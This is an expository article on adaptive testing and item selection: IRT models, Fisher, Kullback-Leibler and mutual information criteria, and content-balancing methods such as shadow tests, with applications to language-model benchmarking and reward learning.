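# Adaptive item selection beyond Fisher information: educational tests, AI evaluation and reward learning

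## How an adaptive procedure chooses its next question

An adaptive test measures ability with fewer questions than an ordinary exam by choosing each question based on the answers so far. In an ordinary exam everyone answers the same questions, so strong candidates answer many that are far too easy for them and weak candidates answer many that are far too hard. The examiner learns little about their ability from these answers. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces adaptive testing to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. Computers made it practical, and large examinations such as the GRE and GMAT, used for admission to graduate and business schools, later adopted it.

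AI developers now use the same method for testing language models and for reward learning. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions for models, can hold thousands of questions, and Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that a full run of current safety benchmarks takes on the order of 100,000 responses. In reward learning, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as those people would. Human judgements cost money, so developers want to ask for the most informative ones.

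In all these uses, an item is one question or task, and the item bank is the set of items the procedure can choose from. Ability, written θ, is the number a test estimates for a person or model on a common scale.

### The loop

Every adaptive test runs the same loop. With no answers yet, it starts from a provisional ability value, often the average score (Han, 2018, *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*). The procedure chooses an item to suit that value, observes the answer, and uses all the answers so far to compute a new estimate and a standard error, which indicates how far off the estimate may be. It then checks a stopping rule and, if the test continues, uses the new estimate to choose the next item.

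The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Early in a test, when every answer so far may be right, this estimate can have no finite value, because a higher ability always makes those answers more probable. Many tests therefore begin with a Bayesian estimate, which combines the answers with a prior assumption about how ability is distributed in the population. Han notes that some tests switch to maximum likelihood at the end because the prior biases the score.

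Test makers also differ on when to stop. A fixed number of items gives every candidate the same workload, while a target for the standard error gives every score roughly the same precision. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a standard-error target in ATLAS, a system that gives each language model at least 30 items and stops once the standard error is small enough or the model has answered 500. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, set the number of items in advance. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, aim more to rank several models than to score each one. Their procedure stops when it can order every pair of neighbours in the ranking at a chosen level of confidence, or when the budget runs out, so it uses few items on a model that is already clearly separated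 from the others.

### From answers to an ability

To turn right and wrong answers into an ability, the procedure needs to know how probable each answer was. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give this probability. In the two-parameter version, a candidate of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, its location on the ability scale, and a is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the item separates abilities near that location. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If the discrimination is 2, a candidate one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88 per cent of the time and a candidate one unit below it succeeds 12 per cent of the time. If the discrimination is 1, the figures are 73 and 27 per cent, so a single answer distinguishes the two candidates less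 well.

On a multiple-choice question even a candidate who knows nothing will sometimes be right. The three-parameter version adds a guessing parameter c, a floor below which the probability never falls:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With four equally plausible options, c is about 0.25, and a candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds with probability 0.625, halfway between c and 1. Li and colleagues use this version for language models and interpret c more broadly as the chance that a weak model gets the item right for unintended reasons. Balkır and colleagues instead use a one-parameter model, in which all items share the same discrimination.

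The test maker needs values for a, b and c before the test starts, and gets them through calibration, which estimates item properties from earlier answers. Those answers come from earlier candidates in a school test and from earlier models in model evaluation. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their items on the results of 102 language models, and Li and colleagues used more than 3,000. During the test the procedure treats the calibrated values as known, so an error in them affects every later choice. It also assumes that the candidate's ability stays constant throughout and that, given that ability, one answer does not depend on another.

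### The most informative item

Fisher information measures how much one can expect an answer to narrow the estimate of a parameter, computed at one assumed value of that parameter. For the two-parameter model it is

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It is largest, at 0.25, when the candidate has an even chance of success, and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain, because a predictable answer adds little information. The factor a² reflects the slope of the curve. On an item with a steep curve, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. Information from separate answers adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the sum.

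Maximum-information selection always gives the unused item with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate. In this example, the bank has three items and the candidate's provisional ability is 0. The last two columns show the information of the remaining items after the candidate has answered item A.

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of success at 0 | Information at 0 | If A was right | If A was wrong |
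|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | – | – |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Suppose the test maker's prior for ability is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Item A comes first. If the candidate gets it right, the most probable ability rises from 0 to about 0.52, where the hard item C provides more information than B, so C comes next. If the candidate gets A wrong, the estimate falls to about −0.52. A candidate at that level has almost no chance of answering C correctly, so B is the better choice.

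The differences in information translate directly into test length. A standard error of 0.3 requires a summed information of about 11, which takes 12 answers worth 1.00 each or 45 answers worth 0.25 each. Guessing makes the test longer too. If A were a multiple-choice item with a guessing parameter of 0.25, its information at ability 0 would drop from 1.00 to 0.60, because a right answer might be luck. (Values of a are not always comparable between publications. Han, like many writers on educational testing, puts a constant of 1.702 in front of a, so a discrimination of 1 in that notation is 1.702 in the formula above.)

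Items A and B both sit exactly at the candidate's level, but A provides four times as much information because the formula squares discrimination. Under the two-parameter model, an item with discrimination a can provide at most a²/4, so Hofmann and colleagues expect a test to rarely include items with low discrimination. In Han's four-item example, the item with a discrimination of 0.5 is not the best choice at any ability between −3 and 3. Leaving out such items can improve a test, since many of the low-discrimination benchmark items that Hofmann and colleagues examined had wrong labels.

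However, the rule also gives candidates with similar ability estimates the same few highly discriminating items. All candidates start from the same provisional ability, so they all get the same first item. This concentration is stronger when items differ more in discrimination. Across six safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of discrimination ranged from 46 to 97 per cent of its mean; at the upper end, a few items provide most of the information. When all items have the same discrimination, as in the one-parameter model, the rule picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

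The ability estimate may be badly off after two or three answers, so some selection criteria average the information over a range of abilities.

### Three settings for one loop

The parts of the loop have counterparts in each setting:

| | School test | Model evaluation | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A person | A language model | An annotator |
| Item | A question | A benchmark item | A pair of outputs |
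| Quantity estimated | The person's ability | The model's ability | The reward model's parameters |
| Where item properties come from | Earlier candidates' answers | Earlier models' answers | Features of the two outputs |

The procedure needs few changes for evaluating models. "Ability" takes on a slightly broader meaning. In the safety benchmarks of Spagliardi and colleagues, it means a tendency to respond safely. One of these benchmarks tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so a correct answer counts as unsafe. The range of abilities can also be much wider than in a classroom. Hofmann and colleagues test models at successive stages of training. When they simulated such a training run, the most informative items of one benchmark changed from very easy at the start to very difficult at the end.

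Many tasks for language models, such as summarising or translating, are scored between 0 and 1 rather than marked right or wrong. Balkır and colleagues keep the S-shaped curve for the expected score μ and let the actual score vary around it with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scoring is. They then select items using the information μ(1 − μ)/k, which is the familiar formula with 1/k in place of a². The rest of the loop is unchanged.

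Reward learning departs further from the school test. There the person who answers is also the one under measurement. An annotator, by contrast, answers preference queries, requests to say which of two or more outputs is better, and the developer uses the answers to estimate the parameters of the reward model. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers A as

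p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with the difference in reward in place of a(θ − b). Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

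In the simplest case the reward is linear. A language model turns each prompt and output into a list of numbers, its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are what the developer wants to estimate. If d is the difference between the features of the two outputs, written as a column, the Fisher information from one comparison is

p(1 − p)dd′

where d′ is the same list written as a row. With a single feature this is just p(1 − p)d², the earlier formula with d in place of a. With many features the product dd′ is a square matrix, because an answer can be informative about some weights and say nothing about others. A good query, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain, pairs outputs whose features differ widely but whose comparison is not a foregone conclusion. They liken the opposite case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner,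 whose result offers little insight into either player.

Real reward models are nonlinear neural networks. Shen and colleagues apply the formula to the network's last layer, which is linear, and treat that layer's inputs as the features. Such rules often use a local approximation to the reward model, and Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are.

### D-optimal selection

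Matrices, unlike single numbers, have no natural order, so items can't be ranked directly by their information matrices. D-optimal selection chooses the item, or the set of items, that most increases the determinant of the summed information matrix. The inverse of that matrix approximates the uncertainty of the estimates and their correlations. *Optimal Item Calibration in the Context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* explains that the determinant of this inverse reflects the volume of a confidence ellipsoid, the region in which the true parameters plausibly lie. A larger determinant of the information matrix therefore means a smaller region. Educational tests that measure several abilities at once use the same criterion, and *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* applies it to choose one item at a time.

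Suppose a reward model has two weights, and the comparisons so far give a diagonal information matrix with entries 4 and 1. The developer knows the first weight fairly well and the second poorly, and the determinant is 4 × 1 = 4. The developer can ask about one of two new pairs, each with an even chance of either answer. The outputs in the first pair differ only on the first feature, by 2, and the outputs in the second pair differ only on the second feature, also by 2. Each pair would add 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the diagonal entry for its feature. The first pair would raise the determinant to 5 × 1 = 5 and the second to 4 × 2 = 8, so D-optimal selection chooses the second.

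More generally, if M is the information matrix so far, a new comparison multiplies its determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)d′M⁻¹d. Here d′M⁻¹d is approximately the variance of the estimated reward difference between the two outputs. The rule therefore favors pairs where the annotator's answer is hard to predict and the estimate of the reward difference is still imprecise.

At the start, when there are fewer comparisons than weights, the determinant is zero whichever pair comes next, so the rule cannot rank the pairs. Shen and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that adds a prior term to the matrix, and another that counts the information in comparisons already collected. They also select pairs in batches and retrain the reward model after each batch, whereas a school test updates its estimate after every answer.

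Selecting items by information alone creates three problems. It can unbalance the content, because the most informative items at a given ability may come mostly from one subject or type. It overuses a few items and leaves much of the bank unused. It can also seem unfair to test takers, because people who take the same test answer different questions.

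## Choosing a measure of information

Fisher information is a local measure, so an early error in the ability estimate can lead to a poor choice of items. Suppose a candidate's true ability is 0, but a few lucky guesses have pushed the estimate up to 1.5. An item with discrimination 2 and difficulty 1.5 then looks much better than one with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0.5, because its information at 1.5 is 1.00, against 0.20 for the other. At the candidate's true ability, however, the first item yields 0.18 and the second 0.24.

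Guessing causes a further problem under the three-parameter model. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers at each possible ability, can have more than one peak, and maximum-information selection uses only the highest. Veerkamp and Berger (1994), in *Some New Item Selection Criteria for Adaptive Testing*, expect multiple peaks to be common in adaptive tests because these tests are short. In the applications that the psychometrician Frederic Lord studied, multiple peaks did not occur in tests of more than 20 items.

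### Measures that cover a range of abilities

One remedy is to average Fisher information over all the abilities that are still plausible. Let f(θ) be the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the answers so far. The procedure selects the item with the largest value of

∫ I(θ) f(θ) dθ

Veerkamp and Berger weight by the likelihood instead, which is equivalent to assuming a flat prior. They also tried a cruder version that weights all abilities inside a confidence interval equally and excludes the rest.

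Kullback-Leibler information measures how well an item tells two abilities apart, whatever the distance between them. For the current estimate θ̂ and some other ability θ it is

K(θ̂, θ) = p(θ̂) ln[p(θ̂)/p(θ)] + (1 − p(θ̂)) ln[(1 − p(θ̂))/(1 − p(θ))]

This is zero if candidates at both abilities have the same chance of success, and it grows as their chances diverge. When the two abilities are very close, it is approximately half the Fisher information times the squared distance between them. Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying proposed it for adaptive testing in 1996. Since the true ability is unknown, the procedure again averages over the posterior and selects the item with the largest ∫ K(θ̂, θ) f(θ) dθ. The measure also suits pass/fail tests because it indicates how much an item is expected to help in choosing between two hypotheses, as *Item selection in adaptive testing with the sequential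 probability ratio test* (1998) shows.

A test maker can also calculate directly how uncertain the ability would remain after the next answer. The expected posterior variance of an item is

P(right) × Var(θ | right) + P(wrong) × Var(θ | wrong)

and the procedure selects the item for which this is smallest. An early Bayesian procedure, published by R. J. Owen in 1975, replaced the posterior with a normal approximation to keep the calculation manageable. By 1998 computers were fast enough to use the true posterior, as van der Linden (1998), in *Bayesian Item Selection Criteria for Adaptive Testing*, pointed out.

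Mutual information uses entropy in place of variance as the measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a right-or-wrong answer with success probability p is H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. If p̄ is the average chance of success over the posterior, the mutual information between the answer and the ability is

H(p̄) − ∫ H(p(θ)) f(θ) dθ

Mutual information is the total uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the ability were known. An item that candidates of every ability have an even chance of answering correctly therefore scores zero. Developers also use mutual information to choose preference queries.

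To compare the measures on the two items above, suppose the ability is equally likely to be 0 or 1.5 and has no other possible value. Its variance before the next answer is then 0.56.

| Measure | Discrimination 2, difficulty 1.5 | Discrimination 1, difficulty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information at 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Fisher information at 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Fisher information, averaged | 0.59 | 0.22 |
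| Kullback-Leibler information, 1.5 against 0 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Expected posterior variance (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Mutual information | 0.14 | 0.06 |

All four alternatives select the harder item, as Fisher information at the wrong estimate did. A candidate at 1.5 answers this item correctly half the time and a candidate at 0 only 5 per cent of the time, so the response is good evidence of which ability is right. For the easier item, the chances are 73 and 38 per cent. Although the harder item is poor for separating abilities close to 0, it is good for detecting an estimate that is 1.5 too high. Averaged Fisher information would be higher for the easier item only if the posterior put more than about 94 per cent of its weight on 0. A bad estimate is therefore less harmful here than one would expect from the Fisher information at the true ability.

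Averaging information over a range of abilities can change which item is chosen when items differ in guessing. Barrada, Olea and colleagues (2009), in *Item Selection Rules in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compare an item with discrimination 2 and a guessing parameter of 0.4 with one that has discrimination 1 and no guessing, both with difficulty 0. (Their formula multiplies discrimination by 1.7.) The first item is more informative at abilities close to 0, but its information falls off quickly. If the procedure averages over an interval centred on 0 and wider than 1.1, it chooses the second item.

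### What the measures cost to compute

Fisher information at a point takes one evaluation per item. The averages take one at each of many abilities, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a grid. In 1994 Veerkamp and Berger needed about nine seconds to select one item from a bank of 200 by likelihood-weighted information, compared with a tenth of a second by the ordinary rule. By 2020 the difference no longer mattered. *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules* (Sorrel, Barrada and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.3 milliseconds per item for Fisher information and 11.2 for Kullback-Leibler information. The slowest rule in the paper took 219 milliseconds. It averages Kullback-Leibler information over every pair of plausible abilities, so it needs no current estimate.

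Computing expected posterior variance requires two new posteriors for each candidate item, one for a right answer and one for a wrong one. This is easy to do on a grid when there is a single ability. With several abilities the grid becomes too large, so the procedure has to use random samples from the posterior. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) computes mutual information faster in this setting by drawing one set of samples and reweighting it for each possible answer.

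### How long the advantage lasts

As answers accumulate, the posterior narrows to a small region around the true ability, where the measures mostly select the same items. *Computerized Adaptive Testing Under Nonparametric IRT Models* finds that selection by Kullback-Leibler information or by entropy becomes equivalent to maximum-information selection in a long test. Any advantage of one measure over another must therefore come early in the test.

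In Chang and Ying's pilot simulations, Kullback-Leibler selection had less bias and lower mean squared error than the usual rule in many conditions. Later comparisons found smaller gains. In *A Comparison of Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages*, Chen, Ankenmann and Chang (2000) compared two averaged versions of Fisher information and two versions of Kullback-Leibler information with the usual rule. All four did slightly better early in the test for candidates with abilities of −3 and −2, but none was more precise than the usual rule in tests of more than 10 items.

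Part of the gain in such comparisons comes from the way the test estimates ability. Veerkamp and Berger simulated tests of up to 60 items from banks of 200 and 400. Likelihood-weighted information beat Fisher information at the maximum-likelihood estimate, especially for very high and very low abilities. But Fisher information did about as well when they computed it at the posterior mean, the average of the plausible abilities weighted by their probability. Sorrel and colleagues found the same pattern 26 years later. They simulated 140,000 test takers on ten banks of 500 items each and measured the root mean square error, a typical distance between estimated and true ability. After nine items it was as follows:

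| Selection rule | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information at the estimate | 0.568 | 0.484 |
| Kullback-Leibler information, weighted | 0.492 | 0.493 |
| Kullback-Leibler information over all pairs | 0.463 | 0.469 |
| Variance of the chance of success | 0.484 | 0.492 |

Switching to the posterior mean removes most of the disadvantage of Fisher information, and only the rule that averages over all pairs stays clearly ahead. The switch is also easier than replacing the selection rule. By about 20 items, Sorrel and colleagues saw no overall difference between the rules with either estimate.

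The all-pairs rule improves on Fisher information most for weak test takers, a large difference that overall averages hide. With maximum-likelihood estimation, test takers with an ability of −2 had an error of 0.85 after ten items under Fisher information and 0.49 under the all-pairs rule. After 20 items, their errors were still 0.45 and 0.33. At an ability of 1, the errors after ten items were 0.40 and 0.42. This is probably because a few lucky guesses can push weak test takers' estimates far too high.

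In these simulations, the procedure could choose any item in the bank, which operational tests rarely allow. Chen and Ankenman (2004), in *Effects of Practical Constraints on Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages*, added constraints in steps. With no constraints, posterior-weighted Fisher and Kullback-Leibler information tended to beat ordinary Fisher information for extreme abilities in tests of fewer than 10 items. Once the procedure also had to balance content, and especially once it had to limit how often each item appeared, Chen and Ankenman could no longer conclude that the weighted rules were better.

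In *Bayesian Item Selection in Constrained Adaptive Testing Using Shadow Tests*, Veldkamp (2010) reached a similar result under more demanding conditions. He simulated an adaptive version of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 753 items, 94 constraints and a target exposure rate of at most 0.25. The criteria differed slightly after 10 items and hardly at all beyond 20, except for a version of Owen's procedure that performed worse. Most of the selected items were the same under each criterion, but in a different order. This surprised Veldkamp, because van der Linden had found lower errors for Bayesian criteria even in tests of 30 items. Veldkamp believes the results differed because van der Linden's simulation used background information about each candidate to set the prior.

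The choice of measure is therefore unlikely to have much effect on accuracy in tests of 20 items or more, such as ATLAS, which gives every language model at least 30. An averaged measure is more likely to help in very short tests, or with models near the bottom of the scale, such as the early training checkpoints in Hofmann and colleagues' work. None of these simulations used answers from language models, so a developer would need to check these conclusions on real benchmark data.

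All of these criteria also look only one answer ahead. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* instead trains a neural network on simulated tests to reach a target precision with as few items as possible. On a bank of 57 items for assessing cognitive impairment, the network needed an average of 11.2 items, compared with 12.6 for mutual information, the next best method. In a second simulation with 150 items, the differences in error between methods shrank as the tests approached 50 items.

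### Accuracy and item use

A more accurate criterion can make the overuse of items worse. Veerkamp and Berger show that, under the two-parameter model, an item's information summed over the whole ability scale equals its discrimination. A criterion that averages information over a wider range of abilities therefore depends more on discrimination, and tends to choose the same highly discriminating items whatever the candidate's ability.

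Barrada and colleagues measured this effect by comparing six rules on simulated banks of 500 items, with 5,000 test takers per bank and tests of up to 20 items. Four of the rules used Fisher or Kullback-Leibler information, averaged either over an interval or with the likelihood as the weight. Kullback-Leibler information weighted by the likelihood was the most accurate, but all four produced more test overlap than ordinary Fisher information. These four rules tended to select the rare items with high discrimination and a low guessing parameter. In banks where difficult items tended to be more discriminating, Fisher information averaged over an interval increased overlap without improving accuracy.

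The sixth rule, which uses the geometric mean of Fisher information over an interval, avoided the trade-off. The geometric mean penalises uneven values: 4 and 6 have the same ordinary mean as 1 and 9, but a geometric mean of 4.9 rather than 3. Highly discriminating items have tall, narrow information curves, so the rule passes over them while the interval is wide and uses them later, when the estimate is better. Some tests achieve a similar order by sorting the item bank into strata by discrimination. In tests of more than five items, the rule had lower error and less overlap than ordinary Fisher information, though the gain in accuracy was very small when difficulty and discrimination were unrelated.

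Even so, Barrada and colleagues judged that all six rules produced more overlap than test makers usually accept. A test maker who wants to spread item use further has to control it separately. *Bayesian information theoretic model-averaging stochastic item selection for computer adaptive testing* (2025) does so by choosing items at random, with probabilities derived from an information criterion. On the eight scales of a work disability assessment, this method spread item use better than earlier methods without making the tests longer or less accurate.

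Changing the measure does not balance content either. Every formula above depends only on the chance of a right answer at each ability, so two items with the same response curve get the same score whether they test algebra or geometry. Content rules must be added as separate constraints, and some measures are easier to combine with constraints than others. Before giving each item, Veldkamp's method assembles a complete test that satisfies every rule. This is efficient only if a test's value is the sum of its items' values. Posterior-weighted Fisher and Kullback-Leibler information add up this way, but posterior variance does not. Measures that account for future answers would have to cover every possible pattern of answers to the remaining items, about 560 trillion patterns with 49 items left. For these measures, Veldkamp proposes a simpler procedure that picks the best next item and checks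 only that a valid test can still be completed with it.

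## Balancing content in educational tests

A mathematics test usually reports a single score for algebra and geometry together. Two candidates' scores are comparable only if the candidates answered a similar mix of algebra and geometry items, and choosing items by Fisher information does not control that mix.

Suppose the algebra items have a discrimination of 2 and the geometry items a discrimination of 1. An algebra item can then provide up to four times as much information as a geometry item, so most candidates get a test that is almost entirely algebra.

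Differences in difficulty can also make the subject tested depend on the candidate's ability. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1.5, but the algebra items are hard, with a difficulty of 1, and the geometry items are easy, with a difficulty of −1. For a candidate whose ability is 1, an algebra item provides information of 0.56 and a geometry item only 0.10. For a candidate at −1, the figures are reversed. The strong candidate therefore takes an algebra test and the weak candidate a geometry test, but the item response model treats the two subjects as one ability and puts both scores on the same scale. If a candidate is much better at one subject than the other, the score depends on which subject the procedure selected.

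Stocking and Swanson (1993), in *A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing*, show how large the imbalance can be. They simulated a 27-item adaptive version of an 85-item verbal test that was supposed to include exactly six analogies and five sentence completions. When they dropped almost all the content rules, candidates got an average of 0.9 analogies and 9.5 sentence completions, and nobody in a typical group of test takers would have received the required six analogies.

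Van der Linden argued in 2000 that people will accept adaptive testing only if it also takes seriously a test's many non-statistical specifications (quoted in Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007, *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*). Otherwise, content may become unbalanced at some ability levels, or the test may be unfair to groups such as minorities.

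These specifications cover much more than subject matter. *Method and apparatus for administration of computerized adaptive tests* (Swanson and Stocking, 1997), a patent held by ETS, lists typical ones. A test maker may fix the share of arithmetic items that involve fractions, vary the position of the correct answer, or limit references to golf and country clubs because they might seem to favour wealthy candidates. No item may give away the answer to another. Swanson and Stocking typically had to satisfy between 50 and 300 such rules at once.

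### Quotas

The simplest method is a test script, which sets the subject of each item position in advance. If the third item must be geometry, the procedure picks the most informative geometry item. Scripts are easy to use, but Han points out that each script works for only one test length and that every item must belong to exactly one category. When a test must balance several properties, each combination of them needs its own category. Ten properties with two values each produce more than 1,000 combinations, which leaves very few items in each.

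Kingsbury and Zara's 1989 method replaces the script with a target percentage for each subject. After each answer, it finds the subject whose share of the items given so far is furthest below its target, and gives the most informative item from that subject. Percentages also work when the test has no fixed length. However, the order of subjects is predictable, and the method often forces a choice of subject when enough of the test remains to meet the targets later.

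Leung, Chang and Hau later relaxed the method to give the most informative item from any subject that has not yet reached its maximum. Bengs, Brefeld and Kröhne (2018), in *Adaptive item selection under matroid constraints*, prove that this change makes the method optimal for upper limits on a single set of non-overlapping categories. Under such limits, it selects the same items as the shadow test, the most elaborate method described here.

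### Weighted deviations

Quotas of this kind do not handle many overlapping rules well. An item may count at once as an analogy, as a science item and as an item whose correct answer is option B. Stocking and Swanson's weighted deviations method treats all such rules as desirable properties, each with a weight. For each unused item, the procedure works out how far the finished test would miss each rule if it gave that item next. It then selects the item with the smallest value of

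Σ wⱼdⱼ + w₀d₀

Here dⱼ is how far the test would fall below the lower limit of rule j or exceed its upper limit, and wⱼ is the weight of that rule. The last term treats information as one more rule. Its target is set too high to reach, so a more informative item always has a smaller d₀.

Calculating dⱼ requires an estimate of what the rest of the test will contain. The procedure in Swanson and Stocking's patent uses the item bank for this estimate, assuming that the remaining items will have each property in the same proportion as the bank. Suppose a 20-item test needs six geometry items, a fifth of the bank is geometry, and two of the first ten items were geometry. If the next item is also geometry, the projected total is 3 + 9 × 0.2 = 4.8 geometry items, a shortfall of 1.2. If the next item is algebra, the shortfall is 2.2. The smaller shortfall favors the geometry item, but the procedure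 can still choose a sufficiently informative algebra item if the geometry rule has a low weight.

There is no formula for the weights. For the verbal test, which had 41 content rules, test specialists simulated the test, looked at the violations and adjusted the weights. They started with 25 items and lengthened the test until they were satisfied with both its content and its precision.

The final 27-item test had a reliability of 0.91, the same as the average 85-item paper test. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. Without most of the content rules, reliability was 0.94, so the rules raised the share of variation due to error from 6 to 9 per cent. The constrained test drew on twice as many of the bank's items, which probably limited the loss of reliability.

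Some imbalance remained. The specification allowed one or two antonyms about human relations, but about 65 per cent of a typical group would have received more or fewer. Many candidates of above-average ability got three or four. Averages over all candidates rarely fell outside the specified limits, so a test maker who looked only at them would have missed most of these violations.

### The maximum priority index

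Cheng and Chang (2009), in *The maximum priority index method for severely constrained item selection*, proposed a simpler way to combine information with content rules. The procedure multiplies each item's information by a factor for every rule that applies to the item, and gives the item with the highest product. In the notation of Born and Frey (2017), in *Heuristic Constraint Management Methods in Multidimensional Adaptive Testing*, the priority index of item i is

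PIᵢ = Iᵢ × ∏ₖ (wₖfₖ)^cᵢₖ, with fₖ = (bₖ − xₖ) / bₖ

The weight wₖ is the importance of rule k. The rule's quota is bₖ, and xₖ is the number of items already given that count towards it, so fₖ is the fraction of the quota still open. The exponent cᵢₖ is 1 if rule k applies to item i and 0 otherwise, so a rule that does not apply contributes a factor of 1.

If a test needs ten multiple-choice items and the candidate has answered five, the index of every remaining multiple-choice item is half what it would be at the start. Once the candidate has answered all ten, the index is zero. If a rule sets both a minimum and a maximum, the procedure first fills the minimums and then uses the maximums as quotas.

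### The shadow test

The methods above choose one item at a time, so they can adapt to each new ability estimate. But content rules are easier to satisfy when all the items are selected together, as van der Linden (2005) notes in *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing*. The shadow test combines these approaches. Before each item, the procedure assembles a complete test that obeys every rule and includes all the items already given, then shows the candidate only one of its new items.

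Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, write this as an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each item has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the item is in the shadow test and 0 if it is not. The programme is to

maximise Σ Iᵢ(θ̂)xᵢ

subject to

- Σ xᵢ = n, where n is the length of the test
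- l ≤ Σ xᵢ ≤ u for each category of items, where the sum covers only that category and l and u are its limits
- xᵢ = 1 for every item already given

Further constraints can limit totals such as the number of words in the test. Software known as a solver finds the best set of values. The procedure then takes these steps:

1. Solve the programme at the current ability estimate.
2. Give the most informative item in the shadow test that the candidate has not yet seen.
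3. Return the other unseen items to the bank.
4. Update the ability estimate and solve the programme again.

If the first shadow test exists, the procedure can always finish with a test that meets every rule. The shadow test from the previous step meets those rules and contains every item given so far, so in the worst case the candidate gets its remaining items.

### A worked example

Take a four-item test that may contain at most three items from either subject. The bank has four algebra and four geometry items, with the following information at the candidate's current ability estimate:

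| Algebra | Information | Geometry | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.00 | G1 | 0.50 |
| A2 | 0.90 | G2 | 0.45 |
| A3 | 0.80 | G3 | 0.40 |
| A4 | 0.70 | G4 | 0.35 |

For simplicity, suppose at first that the estimate stays fixed during the test. Maximum-information selection then picks all four algebra items and no geometry items, for a total information of 3.40.

With the priority index and all weights equal to 1, A1 also comes first. Two thirds of the algebra quota is then open, so A2 has an index of 0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60 and comes next, ahead of G1 at 0.50. This leaves a third of the algebra quota open, which lowers the index of A3 to 0.27, so G1 is third. G2 is last, because its index of 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30 is still higher than that of A3.

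The best complete test that meets the quotas consists of A1, A2, A3 and G1. The shadow test procedure assembles this test at the start, gives A1, and selects the same four items each time it solves the programme again.

| Method | Items in order | Total information | Information lost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | A1, A2, A3, A4 | 3.40 | – | 0.54 |
| Kingsbury and Zara, equal targets | A1, G1, A2, G2 | 2.85 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
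| Priority index | A1, A2, G1, G2 | 2.85 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Shadow test | A1, A2, A3, G1 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The quota itself accounts for a loss of 0.20, because any test that meets it must include a geometry item. The priority index loses another 0.35 because it lowers the value of A3 while the quota still has room for that item. If the quota were exactly two items per subject, all three constrained methods would choose A1, A2, G1 and G2, and so would have the same loss.

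In a real test, the ability estimate changes as the candidate answers. Suppose the candidate gets A1 and A2 wrong. At the lower estimate, the information of A3 falls to 0.40, while that of G1 rises to 0.60 and that of G2 to 0.55. The best pair to complete the test is now G1 and G2, with a total information of 1.15, compared with 1.00 for A3 and G1. A3 was in the previous shadow test, but the candidate had not seen it, so the procedure can drop it without breaking any rule.

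The relaxed quota method of Leung and colleagues would also have given A1, A2, A3 and G1 while the estimate stayed fixed, and switched to G1 and G2 when the estimate fell. Bengs and colleagues proved this equivalence. If the only rules are limits on one set of separate subjects, the test maker can use a few lines of code instead of a solver.

### How the methods compare

Bengs and colleagues simulated 30-item tests drawn from a bank of 500 items in three content categories. Each test could include at most 11, 18 and 11 items from the respective categories. They used two versions of the bank, one in which difficulty was unrelated to category and one in which the categories differed in average difficulty.

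| | Kingsbury and Zara | Priority index | Shadow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, difficulty unrelated to category | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.409 |
| Standard error, categories differ in difficulty | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.419 |
| Milliseconds per selection, categories differ in difficulty | 0.39 | 0.45 | 13.33 |

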